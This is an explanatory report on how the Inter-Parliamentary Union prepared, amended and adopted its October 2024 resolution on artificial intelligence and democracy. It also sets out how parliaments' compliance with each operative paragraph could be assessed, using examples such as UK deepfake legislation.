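# The Inter-Parliamentary Union's 2024 resolution on artificial intelligence, democracy, human rights and the rule of law

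## How the IPU makes a resolution and how this one was prepared

The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), founded in 1889 and based in Geneva, is the world organization of national parliaments. Its members include 183 of the world's 188 national parliaments, according to the IPU's *Getting started with AI*. In October 2024 delegates to its 149th Assembly unanimously adopted a resolution on how artificial intelligence (AI) affects democracy, human rights and the rule of law. Two members of parliament, one from Canada and one from Tanzania, had spent a year preparing it.

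### Procedure

The Assembly is the IPU's twice-yearly meeting of parliamentary delegations. Under the IPU's *Statutes and Rules* (2024), a Member Parliament may normally send up to eight of its members, or ten if the country has 100 million inhabitants or more. Each Member Parliament normally has at least ten votes, and populous countries have up to 13 more. Canada has 15 in total. Associate members such as the European Parliament may speak but not vote. Delegates vote by roll call unless nobody opposes the decision.

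Four Standing Committees prepare the Assembly's texts, and every Member Parliament has one seat and one substitute on each. The Standing Committee on Democracy and Human Rights prepared the AI resolution.

A resolution normally takes about a year. Any Member Parliament can propose a subject to the committee's Bureau, a smaller steering group, which makes a recommendation to the full committee. Once the committee has chosen a subject, two co-Rapporteurs write a short draft and an explanatory memorandum. The memorandum sets out the background and reasons, and the co-Rapporteurs alone are responsible for it. The committee debates the subject and hears experts. The Secretariat, the IPU's permanent staff, sends the draft to all members, who can propose amendments. Under the rules valid from October 2024, members must submit these at least 21 days before the Assembly opens, though the Forum of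 Women Parliamentarians, the IPU's body of women members, has until the end of the committee's first sitting. The committee then settles the text, and the Assembly votes on it without debating the substance. Apart from drafting corrections, delegates can at that point only reintroduce amendments that the committee has rejected, so the wording depends almost entirely on the committee.

### Legal force

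The IPU's *Guide to drafting IPU resolutions* describes resolutions as "not legally binding" and as political statements. The IPU expects Member Parliaments to turn them into national debate, policy or reform.

The duties that do exist fall on parliaments as IPU members. Under Article 7 of the Statutes, each Member Parliament must submit IPU resolutions within its parliament "in the most appropriate form", communicate them to the government, stimulate their implementation, and inform the Secretariat of the steps taken and the results. Heads of delegation should also report to their national parliaments after each Assembly. The IPU's *Statutes and Rules* (2025) contains the same duty. Some delegations cite Article 7 expressly. Kenya's delegation to the 134th Assembly, for example, did so when it submitted its report in the Parliament of Kenya.

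Article 7 therefore sets a minimum test for any parliament, whatever the resolution asks for. The test is whether the delegation took the text to its parliament, the government received it, and the parliament reported back. The article names no penalty for failing, whereas a parliament that owes two full years of contributions ordinarily loses its votes.

The main evidence of how well members keep the duty is their own answers to an annual survey, which goes to a different group of parliaments each year. The IPU's *147e Assemblée de l'UIP et réunions connexes* (2023) reports a response rate of 71% for 2023. Of the parliaments that responded, 85% had circulated the Assembly's results internally, and nearly half had taken further steps to carry out resolutions from 2022. So about three in five of the parliaments surveyed are known to have circulated the results, which is the easiest part of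 the duty.

### From Luanda to the workshops

Work on the AI resolution began at the 147th Assembly in Luanda, Angola, in October 2023. The committee had two proposals for the subject of its next resolution, one from Morocco and a joint one from Canada and Tanzania. It chose the joint proposal on the Bureau's recommendation, and it approved Michelle Rempel Garner of Canada and Neema Lugangira of Tanzania as co-Rapporteurs. Rempel Garner had sponsored Bill C-249, a 2022 private member's bill on cryptoassets, and Lugangira chaired the African Parliamentary Network on Internet Governance.

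The Canadian Group of the IPU, Rempel Garner's delegation, recorded her case for the subject in its report, *147th IPU Assembly and Related Meetings*. She argued that members of parliament had to understand AI before they could contribute to policy on it, that people were already using it to exploit women and children, and that it could severely disrupt elections. She said the IPU was the best place to start a debate on AI from a parliamentary point of view.

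In December 2023 the co-Rapporteurs planned three online workshops, which the IPU's *Parliaments and AI* (2023) advertised to parliamentarians and parliamentary staff. The dates and speakers below come from Rempel Garner and Lugangira's explanatory memorandum, *The impact of artificial intelligence on democracy* (2024), and the attendance figures are those Lugangira gave the committee in March.

| Date (2024) | Subject | Speakers | Parliamentarians |
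|---|---|---|---|
| 22 January | Recent advances in AI | Yoshua Bengio, founder of the Mila research institute in Montreal; Inma Martinez, Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence | 204 |
| 15 February | Emerging impacts on society | Joel Blit, economist, University of Waterloo; Philip Thigo, adviser to the Kenyan government; Tawfik Jelassi, UNESCO | 101 |
| 6 March | Global responses | Carol Roach, Bahamian Ministry of Economic Affairs; Martin Ulbrich, European Commission; Quintin Chou-Lambert, office of the UN technology envoy | 147 |

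Lugangira said the participants came from 110 national parliaments. The three figures add up to 452 attendances, though presumably some people came more than once. Denis Naughten, an Irish parliamentarian, chaired the IPU's Working Group on Science and Technology and moderated the third session. He said in *The Artificial Intelligence podcasts* that Bengio covered the basics of AI and the difficulties that parliamentarians face with it. The speakers came from universities, governments and international bodies, and none represented a company that builds AI systems.

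Also in March, the co-Rapporteurs sent written comments to the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, which had published an interim report called *Governing AI for Humanity*. By their own account, they argued that parliaments connect international commitments to people's lives through legislation and oversight. They wrote that governments too often negotiate without consulting their legislatures, and that gaps in implementation follow. They asked the panel to insist on a role for parliaments at national, regional and international level.

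### The committee debate of 25 March 2024

The committee held its preparatory debate in Geneva during the 148th Assembly, before the resolution was drafted. The co-Rapporteurs opened with short statements, followed by two UN officials. Tomas Lamanauskas of the International Telecommunication Union cited a survey in which about 60% of responding countries had no AI strategy and 83% had no AI regulations. Prateek Sibal of UNESCO described seven ways of regulating AI, from principles without enforcement to criminal penalties, and said that no single one was correct.

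Speakers from 30 national parliaments and the Arab Parliament followed. The IPU's summary record paraphrases their speeches. Many described their own country's plans and few answered one another, so readers have to compare the speeches to find most of the disagreements. No delegation from the United States, home to many of the largest AI developers, attended the Assembly.

Speakers differed most sharply over how far international rules should bind states. F. Oncu of Türkiye wanted a strict international control mechanism, with binding regulation and sanctions to keep AI from contributing to violence. M. Al-Shammari of the Arab Parliament called for an international convention, and M. Almheri of the United Arab Emirates for an "effective and agile" agreement. A. Naderi of Iran argued instead that rules adopted by some states should not become models for the rest, and that each state should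 legislate according to its national context. Tian Xuejun of China took a middle position, favouring an international agreement on AI ethics and a universally recognized governance framework, provided that the framework respected national governance of AI.

Without naming any country, Tian also objected to countries that build exclusive blocs to hold back others' AI development, attach ideological labels to them, or disrupt the supply chain through technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures. O. Zhmerenetskyi of Ukraine wanted restrictions of this kind. He said that technological progress in the hands of totalitarian regimes would be a threat similar to nuclear weapons, and that it was vital to keep Russia and other "malicious regimes" from using new technology for aggression. A text that satisfied both men could include very little about access to the technology.

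J.K. Waweru of Kenya raised a different inequality. He said that much African knowledge, belief and culture is passed on by word of mouth, so it is missing from the internet, where developers gather data for their systems. He asked whether languages, religions and tribes that are absent online would die out. Kenya was setting up 1,450 digital innovation hubs so that people could contribute data, and he invited investors to build data centres there. In her summing-up, Rempel Garner singled out his point about oral traditions.

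Speakers expressed more worry than disagreement about elections. A. Schäfer of Germany noted that more than 60 countries would hold parliamentary elections in 2024 and that AI could interfere with the results. He proposed that members compare their experiences at the October Assembly. V. Bahanda of Malaysia said AI could make elections more efficient but could also help someone manipulate them.

M.M. Mekeng of Indonesia raised the risk of extinction from AI, citing a statement by the Center for AI Safety, a US research organization, that treats it as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The IPU's concept note for the sitting, *Debate preparatorio sobre la Resolución El impacto de la inteligencia artificial* (2024, Spanish translation), had already mentioned this possibility. Lamanauskas said that people increasingly viewed AI as an existential threat but that the reality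 was more complex, and K. Slassi of Morocco considered misinformation the greatest threat for the time being.

Delegates also differed over the use of AI in surveillance. M. Alshowaikh of Bahrain wanted to halt the sale and use of AI that could identify faces and predict behaviour until suitable regulations existed. K. Siachisumo of Zambia reported that his country had begun to introduce AI in video surveillance for policing in certain cities.

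Rempel Garner closed by stressing that almost all the speakers had seen both benefits and harms from AI, and wanted a resolution that reduced risks while leaving room for innovation. Lugangira hoped for proposals for a global AI standard. At a workshop the same afternoon, participants said that a handful of multinational corporations in the Global North should not dictate government policy on AI.

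### The draft of 25 July 2024

Four months later the IPU published the co-Rapporteurs' text, as it announced in *Artificial intelligence* (2024). The draft resolution by Rempel Garner and Lugangira (2024), *The impact of artificial intelligence on democracy*, fills two pages. It has ten preambular paragraphs, which give reasons and concerns, and nine operative paragraphs, which call for action:

1. more international cooperation to maximize AI's benefits and prevent risk;
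2. a place for every region, including the Global South, in debates on AI standards;
3. strong national legal frameworks, made quickly, and parliamentary contributions to global ones;
4. an urgent review of existing laws, to find loopholes that AI has opened in protections for democracy, human rights and the rule of law;
5. legislation against deepfake intimate images, meaning sexual or nude images that someone has made or altered with AI, and against the distribution of AI-generated content that spreads hate speech or incites violence;
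6. tools that help people determine the provenance of online content, that is, where it came from and how it was made;
7. high priority for AI in parliamentary debate, with policy that keeps pace with the technology;
8. continuing education about AI, including for parliamentarians;
9. continued attention to responsible AI by parliaments and the IPU.

Paragraph 5 is the easiest to check against a country's laws, because it names specific acts that the law should prevent. A parliament could also show that it had carried out the review in paragraph 4. Whether it had complied with most of the other paragraphs would be open to argument. The co-Rapporteurs set no deadlines, did not say what makes a legal framework "strong", and did not define AI, although Sibal had told the committee that any regulatory framework needed a definition.

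The draft takes up some points from the March debate, including the concern for the Global South. In the preamble, the co-Rapporteurs expressed alarm that big technology companies had lobbied for rules that might mainly benefit those companies. They also noted that countries might be able to adapt existing laws. The draft does not mention elections, although Rempel Garner had used them to argue for the subject in Luanda. It also omits extinction, exclusive blocs, the data missing from Africa, and Al-Shammari's request that parliaments create AI committees.

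Weapons are also absent, probably because another committee had just dealt with them. At the March Assembly, delegates adopted a resolution on autonomous weapon systems and AI. According to *148th IPU Assembly and Related Meetings*, by the Canadian Group of the IPU, India, Iran, Russia, China and Lithuania opposed that entire text, and Canada abstained in committee because it found parts too prescriptive for governments. Rempel Garner had told her committee that she wanted a resolution based on consensus, and the general wording of the July draft suits that aim.

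In the explanatory memorandum, the co-Rapporteurs said their main reason was that legislative oversight had not kept pace with technological change since ChatGPT was launched in 2022. They wrote that unchecked advances were affecting some of the most vulnerable citizens, including people who could not enjoy the benefits, and that existing democratic institutions were also vulnerable. Ten of the memorandum's twelve paragraphs, however, recount the background and preparatory work. The co-Rapporteurs cited no study of the harms they described and did not explain why they had chosen deepfakes and provenance for specific action. The March record has more on both subjects. Lugangira had asked for discussion of deepfakes and online gender-based violence, A. Larouche of Canada had reported that women were particularly concerned about them, and G. Chakor of the Netherlands had called for watermarks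 on AI-generated images and texts that involve copyrighted material.

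## How amendments from 26 parliaments changed the draft

The July draft had 19 paragraphs, and 26 parliaments proposed 194 amendments to it. The Standing Committee on Democracy and Human Rights settled the text in Geneva on 14–16 October 2024, during the 149th Assembly. The result has 40 paragraphs, 15 preambular and 25 operative. All nine of the co-Rapporteurs' original calls for action remain in some form, so nearly all the growth came from other delegations.

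### The sittings and the adoption

In its official results, the IPU (2024) lists three committee sittings, chaired by the Vice-President, A. Torosyan of Armenia. Rempel Garner and Lugangira introduced their draft, Lugangira by remote link. The IPU's programme scheduled a debate and the start of drafting for 14 October, further drafting for 15 October and adoption for 16 October. The drafting took place in plenary, with the whole committee working on the text instead of a small group.

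The Forum of Women Parliamentarians had examined the draft on 13 October and added three amendments, which Véronique Riotton of France presented to the committee. According to the French delegation's *Compte rendu de la participation du Groupe français de l'Union interparlementaire*, Forum participants warned that AI could reproduce existing prejudices and amplify violence against women. They also called for measures to encourage girls to study science and technology.

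On 16 October the co-Rapporteurs presented a revised text, which the committee adopted by acclamation, without a counted vote. The Assembly adopted it unanimously the next day. The final version differs from the text that Rempel Garner and Lugangira brought to the Assembly only in small grammatical corrections. One error in paragraph 10, "as well to as to prevent", appears in both versions.

No parliament appears to have formally expressed reservations about the AI resolution. The IPU recorded none, though it did record reservations from Argentina, Palestine and Russia at the same closing sitting about the procedure behind a separate emergency resolution on multilateralism. The IPU published no list of votes on the AI resolution, so the best evidence that a particular parliament assented is that its delegation attended. Three of the 26 parliaments that had proposed amendments, Indonesia,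 Nicaragua and Pakistan, are not among the 129 Member Parliaments on the IPU's attendance list.

Searches found no summary record of the committee's October sittings, although the IPU does keep such records. Its *Summary Records of the Proceedings* for the following Assembly lists the approval of one for the October session of the Standing Committee on Peace and International Security. Without an equivalent for this committee, readers can see what delegations proposed and what went into the text, but seldom who argued against a proposal or why.

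Delegations' own reports supply a little of the missing information. Florence Blatrix Contat of France told the committee that her group supported the spirit of the draft, including its concern that multinational technology companies could have too much influence in making the rules. The *Report of the Canadian Group of the Inter-Parliamentary Union* records Senator Salma Ataullahjan's warning that decisions made with AI could be inaccurate or discriminatory. Neither report describes an exchange between delegations.

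### Where the new paragraphs came from

Thailand proposed the most amendments to Rempel Garner and Lugangira's draft, with 22, followed by France with 20, South Africa with 18, Sweden with 16 and Nicaragua with 15. Comparing the list of amendments with the adopted resolution shows that 15 of the 25 operative paragraphs are new and come mainly from a single delegation's proposal.

| Paragraph | Subject | Main source | What the committee changed |
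|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Digital divides | Romania | Nothing |
| 5 | Contents of legal frameworks | France | Added "by AI technology" |
| 8 | Women and girls in science and technology | Romania | Nothing |
| 9 | Bias in training data and algorithms | France | Nothing |
| 12 | Linguistic and cultural diversity | South Africa | Removed "Also" |
| 14 | Parliaments' own capacity | Romania | Added sharing of knowledge and good practice, which Thailand had proposed |
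| 15 | Labour market | Bahrain | Moved it from the preamble and added education and training, which Sweden had proposed |
| 16 | Public awareness | South Sudan | Removed "Also" |
| 18 | Surveillance and privacy | Thailand | Minor rewording |
| 19 | Decoupling of data sets and models | Germany | Minor rewording |
| 20 | Independent research | Sweden | Removed the reference to political and commercial interests |
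| 21 | Research on global challenges | Bahrain | Nothing |
| 22 | Disclosure by companies | Bahrain | Nothing |
| 23 | Cybersecurity standards | Bahrain | Nothing |
| 24 | Parliamentary input to multilateral processes | Romania | Removed the references to the UN |

Nine of the other ten operative paragraphs are revised versions of the nine in Rempel Garner and Lugangira's July draft. The remaining one, paragraph 7, concerns AI-assisted gender-based violence. Neither it nor a preambular paragraph on deepfakes that silence women in politics has a counterpart in the list of 194. The Forum of Women Parliamentarians probably supplied both. Marie-Noëlle Battistel, a French member, told the Assembly during its general debate that the Forum was concerned about AI-related violence against women, particularly in politics. Gender is one of the subjects that grew most. The July draft mentions women and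 girls once, in the preamble, while four of the adopted operative paragraphs deal with them.

Proposing many amendments did not guarantee influence. China proposed only two, and the committee used both. One became the resolution's opening paragraph, unchanged, which reaffirms international law and the UN Charter and recalls the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The other, slightly reworded, added well-being and sustainable development to the paragraph on parliamentary debate. Russia proposed 11 amendments, but the resolution contains none of the wording it wanted to add.

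Some additions also return to points from the March debate that the July draft had left out. Paragraph 12, on multilingual training data, partly addresses Waweru of Kenya's point about African knowledge missing from the internet, although it does not mention oral traditions. Paragraph 14 includes establishing "specialized bodies", which is close to the Arab Parliament's request for AI committees.

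The Groupe français de l'UIP lists five substantial gains, but only three appear in the resolution in wording that France proposed. These are in paragraph 5, paragraph 9 and a preambular paragraph on economic inequality. The other two are warnings about the use of AI to control populations and about disinformation campaigns. The resolution covers both subjects, but in wording closer to amendments from Thailand and South Africa. France had also proposed that parliaments take measures against disinformation campaigns, but no operative paragraph contains that request. French delegates may well have argued for the language that replaced theirs, but the texts don't show whether they did.

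### Decoupling and multilateral processes

Paragraph 19, among the least expected additions, urges parliaments and the IPU to argue against the "international decoupling" of AI models and data sets. Its stated aims are to avoid censorship and to keep systems open to one another. The resolution does not define decoupling, but the term presumably means separating national technologies so that data and models from one country can no longer be used in another.

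Germany proposed this wording, but it partly overlaps with China's March complaint about exclusive blocs and disrupted supply chains. In October, Iran proposed a paragraph on the same theme, using Tian Xuejun's phrase "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". Russia proposed one expressing concern about sanctions on AI systems and equipment. The committee accepted neither. Germany's version covers data sets and models without mentioning equipment, and it gives censorship as a reason, so critics of trade restrictions and critics of state censorship could both cite it.

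The paragraph is also hard to reconcile with the committee's additions on sovereignty. One government could defend keeping its citizens' data within its borders as national sovereignty, while another could describe the same policy as decoupling. The resolution gives parliaments no way to decide between these readings. It also calls only for advocacy here, so a parliament could comply with a speech or a motion.

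Paragraph 24 is addressed only to the IPU, which should "explore modalities" of giving parliaments a say in AI-related processes at multilateral organizations. Romania's version named the UN and its future Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The broader wording lets the IPU approach any international organization, but it no longer names the one forum where an observer could easily check whether parliaments had obtained a role. The IPU could arguably satisfy the paragraph just by studying the options. The committee also left out a Swiss proposal to involve parliamentarians in policy dialogues on AI, including the parliamentary track of the UN's Internet Governance Forum.

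### Where the text became softer and where it became harder

In July the co-Rapporteurs wrote that they were "Alarmed" that AI had "already had considerable impacts" on democracy, human rights and the rule of law. India proposed "Noting" instead. France wanted to call the impacts negative, and Romania wanted to call them adverse. The adopted paragraph uses the weaker "Noting" and does not call the impacts considerable or negative, but it is more specific because it gives examples, including privacy violations and misinformation that can undermine democratic institutions.

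The paragraph on legislation lost the most urgency. The July version called on parliaments to "quickly develop" strong legal frameworks, while paragraph 4 of the adopted text says they should "effectively and transparently adopt or maintain" them. "Adopt or maintain" came from Switzerland, and "effectively" had been in an amendment from Azerbaijan. India had proposed that parliaments "show urgency", which would have kept the original sense. The request that parliaments "urgently review" their existing laws was also softened, to "give priority to reviewing" them, a phrase from a Swedish amendment. Delegates kept "urgent" for measures against digital divides and "accelerate" for efforts against privacy violations.

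Under the new paragraph 4, a parliament that already has strong AI laws can comply by keeping them, which is reasonable. But a parliament with weak laws can also claim to comply, since the resolution still does not define "strong". The change from "develop" to "adopt" makes the paragraph stricter in one respect, because a parliament can spend years developing a law without passing it.

The original draft did not mention national sovereignty. Nicaragua proposed references to it in several places, and Iran wanted the preamble to mention the sovereign equality of states. The committee added to the preamble that any initiative to regulate AI should recognize the principle of national sovereignty. It also added State sovereignty to the list of things parliaments should protect when they review their laws. Paragraph 4 still includes a request that parliaments contribute to global standards, and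 delegates did not settle what should happen when a global standard conflicts with a national preference.

The amended draft criticized technology companies more strongly than the July draft. India had proposed replacing the paragraph on their lobbying with one recognizing that companies need to collaborate on safe AI, and South Korea wanted to limit the criticism to "certain" big companies. The committee instead kept the word "Alarmed" and lengthened the paragraph. It added Germany's charge that companies have sought control over training data, and with it the future development of AI, to the detriment of the global community. It also added a list of bad practices proposed by Thailand, including manipulation of personal data and unethical marketing.

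This criticism is in the preamble, which does not call for action, but three operative paragraphs give it some practical form. Paragraph 22 calls for standards that require companies to disclose how they use data and how AI applications reach decisions. Under paragraph 5, laws should hold public and private users of AI accountable and give victims recourse. Paragraph 7 includes better content moderation and procedures for removing illegal content. None of these requirements was in the July draft.

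The committee was less firm about research. Sweden had asked for independent research free of political or commercial interests and biases. Paragraph 20 retains the references to independence and high ethical standards but does not specify what the research should be independent from.

### What the committee left out

The French, German, Lithuanian and Romanian delegations wanted the resolution to mention the Council of Europe's May 2024 Framework Convention on AI, the first legally binding international treaty on the subject. Lithuania's amendment described it as a potential global standard, open to all states. The French delegation reported that it could not get the reference included but did secure paragraph 5, whose principles of transparency, accountability and recourse are also in the convention. Paragraph 4 shares some of the convention's language too, since its Swiss wording, "adopt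 or maintain", also appears in Germany's amendment describing what the treaty's parties commit to do.

The committee left out references to other international texts in the same way. Pakistan, Romania and Thailand had proposed references to UN General Assembly resolutions on AI, and Romania also wanted to welcome the UN's Global Digital Compact. The committee kept Romania's description of the Compact's approach nearly word for word, but applied it to unnamed "ongoing initiatives". The adopted resolution therefore names no treaty, UN resolution or international forum devoted to AI, so parliamentarians have to look elsewhere for a model to follow.

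Several proposals would have given parliaments more definite things to do:

- Germany wanted compulsory watermarking of AI-generated content, meaning a marker that identifies its origin. Russia wanted to delete the whole paragraph on provenance. The adopted paragraph 11 calls for tools that help people verify content, without obliging anyone to label it.
- France recommended regulatory bodies to supervise the development of AI. Paragraph 14 mentions specialized bodies, but as a way for parliaments to build their own capacity.
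- Finland wanted officials to supervise the AI systems that public authorities use and to be responsible for using them. Thailand proposed an adequate degree of human oversight of algorithmic decisions. The resolution does not mention human oversight.
- Bahrain called for legal mechanisms to protect elections from falsified information and manipulation. The word "election" does not appear anywhere in the adopted text.

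The absence of elections is the hardest of these omissions to reconcile with the resolution's title. Rempel Garner had included elections in the original case for the subject. Denmark, France and Thailand also proposed operative wording against misinformation or disinformation. The committee described both problems in the preamble but called for no specific action on either. A parliament could therefore follow all 25 operative paragraphs and still have no rules on AI in election campaigns.

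Amendments that made political accusations against other states also failed, whichever side proposed them. Sweden wanted to name "totalitarian states" alongside the companies that lobby for favourable rules, and to warn that totalitarian regimes might use AI for their own agenda. The final text included neither passage, and it also left out Russian and Iranian complaints about sanctions and coercive measures.

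Austria proposed citing the IPU's March 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons, *Addressing the social and humanitarian impact of autonomous weapon systems and artificial intelligence*, and recalling the danger such weapons pose to human rights without control and explicit regulation. The Philippines wanted to mention a 2024 summit on responsible military AI. The committee used neither proposal, so the October resolution does not cover weapons or cite the March one. An assessment of how a parliament has responded to the IPU on AI would therefore need to include both resolutions.

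### What consensus gained and cost

The March resolution also helps in judging how much the AI resolution's unanimity means. The delegations from India, Iran, Russia, China and Lithuania had opposed the March resolution outright. All five proposed amendments in October and attended the Assembly, and the IPU recorded no reservation from any of them on the AI resolution. Austria's proposed reference to the March resolution would have required them to cite a text they had opposed seven months earlier, but it is unknown whether the proposal failed for that reason.

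Because the vote was unanimous, a member of any of the 129 parliaments can point out that their country's own delegation was present and that nobody objected. This argument is most useful for paragraphs that could embarrass governments, such as paragraph 18, which links political surveillance with AI to the weakening of democracy. But that paragraph covers only "unacceptable" AI practices and "unwarranted" surveillance, and governments rarely describe their own surveillance in those terms. Thailand's original amendment included both words, so the committee did not dilute this proposal.

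The main loss was specific commitments on regulators, compulsory watermarks and human oversight. An outsider could check whether these exist, so including them would have made the resolution a better standard for judging parliaments. Consensus may not explain every omission. With 194 amendments and about two days of drafting, the committee may have dropped some because of length or repetition. Some repetition remains, since paragraphs 14 and 17 both call for training for parliamentarians. The resolution also does not rank its 25 operative paragraphs, so a parliament with little time can choose the easiest ones.

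## What the resolution asks parliaments to do

The 25 operative paragraphs that Rempel Garner and Lugangira presented cover tasks ranging from passing AI laws to training members of parliament. Ten paragraphs address only parliaments (4, 6–9, 12–14, 16 and 18), one addresses only the IPU (24), and two address both (19 and 25). The other twelve do not specify an addressee.

Some of those twelve are among the most concrete paragraphs in the resolution. Paragraph 10 urges "legislative action" against deepfakes, which in practice is a task for parliaments, and paragraph 5 describes what the laws in paragraph 4 should contain. But paragraph 22, on disclosure by companies, could equally be a job for a ministry or a standards body, so a parliament that had done nothing about it could say the job was theirs.

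The verbs also vary in strength. The Assembly "urges" parliaments to act on gender-based violence but only "invites" them to review their laws. Paragraph 20 is weaker still, as it only "notes the need" for independent research.

Like the July draft, the resolution does not define AI or set a deadline or numerical threshold. It also adds no reporting duty of its own, so only the general duty in Article 7 of the IPU's Statutes applies.

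### A test for each task

Since the Assembly set no tests, the ones below are suggestions.

| Task | Paragraphs | Act that would satisfy it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI law | 4, 5 | A law in force that provides transparency, accountability and recourse for victims | The statute, its starting date, cases that victims have brought |
| Review of existing law | 6 | A search for gaps, together with civil society and researchers | A published report and a list of contributors |
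| Gender-based violence, bias and deepfakes | 7–10 | Criminal offences, removal duties for platforms, checks for bias, support for women in science and technology | Statutes, removal times, audits, enrolment figures |
| Provenance, privacy and surveillance | 11, 18 | Support for verification tools, legal limits on surveillance | Working tools, statutes, rulings by courts or regulators |
| Parliament's own expertise | 14, 17 | Training, a specialized body, regular contact with experts | Attendance figures, mandates, committee reports |
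| Debate and public awareness | 13, 16, 25 | Regular debates, information campaigns with the government | The parliamentary record, campaign budgets |
| Languages, jobs, research, company disclosure, cybersecurity | 12, 15, 20–23 | Funding, retraining programmes, disclosure rules, security standards | Budgets, published standards, companies' disclosures |
| Access and the Global South | 1–3 | Spending on connectivity and skills, scrutiny of the government's position in international talks | Figures on internet use by region and sex, records of hearings |

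### AI laws and legal reviews

For paragraph 4, an assessor should first check whether a law has passed. The IPU's *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025), a tracker that covered 68 countries by May 2026, includes both passed and pending laws. Kazakhstan's parliament passed a general AI law in October 2025, and Viet Nam's passed one in December. Bahrain's upper house approved a 38-article law in April 2024, but the tracker still lists it as under review in the lower house, so Bahrain has not yet "adopted" it.

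Other cases are harder to classify. The EU AI Act covers every member state, and the IPU notes that the Act reduces the need for national legislation. A French or German delegation could reasonably cite it, although its own parliament did not pass it. China regulates generative AI through measures that government agencies issued in 2023. The IPU describes these as an administrative guideline rather than a formal legislative act, but paragraph 4 covers "legal frameworks and policies", so China could argue that they count.

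Paragraph 4 does not define "strong", but paragraph 5 partly makes up for this by setting three requirements that a reader can look for in a statute. El Salvador's 2025 law sets principles for the ethical use of AI but exempts pilot tests from liability. El Salvador could still say that it has a legal framework for responsible AI, even though the exemption fits poorly with accountability and recourse.

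South Africa offers a partial example of the review that paragraph 6 calls for. According to the IPU, the country's existing laws, including the Cybercrimes Act, were not designed for harms such as algorithmic bias and synthetic content, and a parliamentary committee intends to amend the Electronic Communications Act. Paragraph 6 does not require parliaments to publish their findings, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether a parliament that has published nothing has carried out a review.

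### Violence, bias and surveillance

In practice, a parliament meets paragraph 7 if the law requires platforms to moderate content and give users an accessible way to report abuse.

The IPU's *Combating non-consensual intimate imagery* (2026) reports that South Korea's National Assembly raised the maximum sentence to seven years and made it a crime to possess or view sexual deepfakes in September 2024, a month after Telegram channels were exposed for distributing such images of students, teachers and soldiers. Reforms also brought faster removal of images and support centres for victims. Kim Nam-hee, a member of the Assembly, told the IPU that the reforms had measurably reduced the circulation of illegal deepfakes. She was assessing her own parliament's work, so figures on complaints and removal times would be better evidence.

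Paragraph 9 asks parliaments to "ensure" that AI does not perpetuate discrimination from biased data and algorithms. No parliament could guarantee that, so an assessor would have to judge what it has done to reduce the risk. In December 2025 an Irish parliamentary committee recommended mandatory impact assessments for high-risk AI systems. A law requiring them would be good evidence of such action, but a recommendation is only a first step. Paragraph 8 is even looser, asking parliaments only to "promote" laws and policies that help women and girls enter science and technology.

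A company could satisfy most of paragraph 11 without any parliament's help by releasing a tool that checks where an image came from. Viet Nam's law goes further by requiring labels on AI-generated content.

Paragraph 18 is difficult to test because of its qualifiers, but parliaments can at least find out what their governments are doing. Members of Argentina's Congress have proposed a resolution asking the Ministry of Security to report on the functions and technologies of its new AI unit. Members would need this information to decide what surveillance to limit, though the request itself would not limit any.

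### Expertise and public debate

Paragraph 14 is probably the easiest to check. Ireland established a committee on AI in May 2025, and Malta approved one that July. In South Africa, the Deputy Speaker is leading training for members of parliament. Finland's Committee for the Future, which the IPU describes as the first of its kind, dates from 1993. But paragraph 14 asks parliaments to "strengthen" their capacity, so an old body should count only if it has taken on new work. Attending a training course is also weak evidence that members later questioned ministers or amended bills more effectively.

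Paragraph 13 urges parliaments to give AI debates high priority, and Denmark's annual debate on digital development is good evidence that it does this. Paragraph 16 covers public awareness. Kenya's National Assembly adopted a motion in June 2025 that called for awareness programmes, but whether Kenya satisfies the paragraph depends on whether the government runs them. Paragraph 25 asks parliaments to keep paying attention to responsible AI, and almost any of these activities would qualify.

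### Tasks that parliaments share with others

Governments, companies and universities would carry out most of what the remaining paragraphs ask for, so a parliament's own part is hard to isolate. Danish members, for example, proposed a Danish large language model, which would support the linguistic diversity mentioned in paragraph 12. Parliament rejected the proposal, so it would not appear in a list of adopted measures, but the IPU says the idea influenced the formation of a consortium of Danish businesses and organizations.

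Compliance with paragraph 15 is easier to check, because it says a labour market strategy should include education, training and support for affected workers. A Philippine bill on retraining and reskilling would cover part of this if it passed. Paragraph 21 calls for research on epidemics, public health, education and climate change, which parliaments would mainly support through funding. Paragraph 22 does not say how much companies should disclose, so a short notice might be enough to comply.

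Paragraph 23 concerns the security of AI systems themselves. Sri Lanka's planned Cyber Security Bill aims to protect the country's digital systems from AI-driven threats, which a law could do without securing AI systems.

Paragraphs 1–3 call for more international cooperation, urgent measures against digital divides, and equal participation by all countries in debates on AI rules. No parliament can achieve these goals alone. Rempel Garner and Lugangira noted in their memorandum that 2.6 billion people were still offline. A parliament can fund internet connections at home and question its government about international negotiations, but it can't secure the Global South's "active presence" in them.

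### Paragraph 10 tested against UK law

Paragraph 10 calls on legislators to act against creating or distributing deepfake intimate images. It also asks them to act against people who distribute other material made with AI, if that material spreads hate speech or stirs up violence, and it mentions gender-based violence in particular. It does not cover creating hateful content without distributing it.

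In 2025, the UK Parliament passed a law covering the first request. Section 138 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* makes it an offence to intentionally create a "purported intimate image" of another person without their consent or a reasonable belief that they consent. The image must look like a photograph or film and appear to show an adult in an intimate state. The section does not mention AI and applies whatever software the offender used, so the resolution's lack of a definition of AI is not a problem here.

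An accused person has a defence if they can prove a reasonable excuse. The maximum prison sentence is six months, rising to 51 weeks if a change to sentencing law takes effect, and a court can impose a fine as well or instead.

The Act received royal assent on 19 June 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Content moderation regulation in Data (Use and Access) Bill*. Ministers brought the offence into force nearly eight months later, on 6 February 2026, through *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*.

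The second request was already law in the UK when the IPU adopted its resolution. Section 188 of the Online Safety Act 2023, which took effect in January 2024, covers sharing or threatening to share images that show "or appear to show" someone in an intimate state. In February, the government confirmed in the House of Lords that this included deepfakes (Parallel Parliament, *AI*, 2024).

The official text of *Part 1 Sexual Offences* marks the new offence of requesting an image as law for England and Wales. The sharing offence has the same extent, so an assessor would need to check Scotland and Northern Ireland separately. Section 138 covers only images of apparent adults. Parliament has legislated separately on children, including in *Child sexual abuse image-generators*, which covers tools for creating child abuse images.

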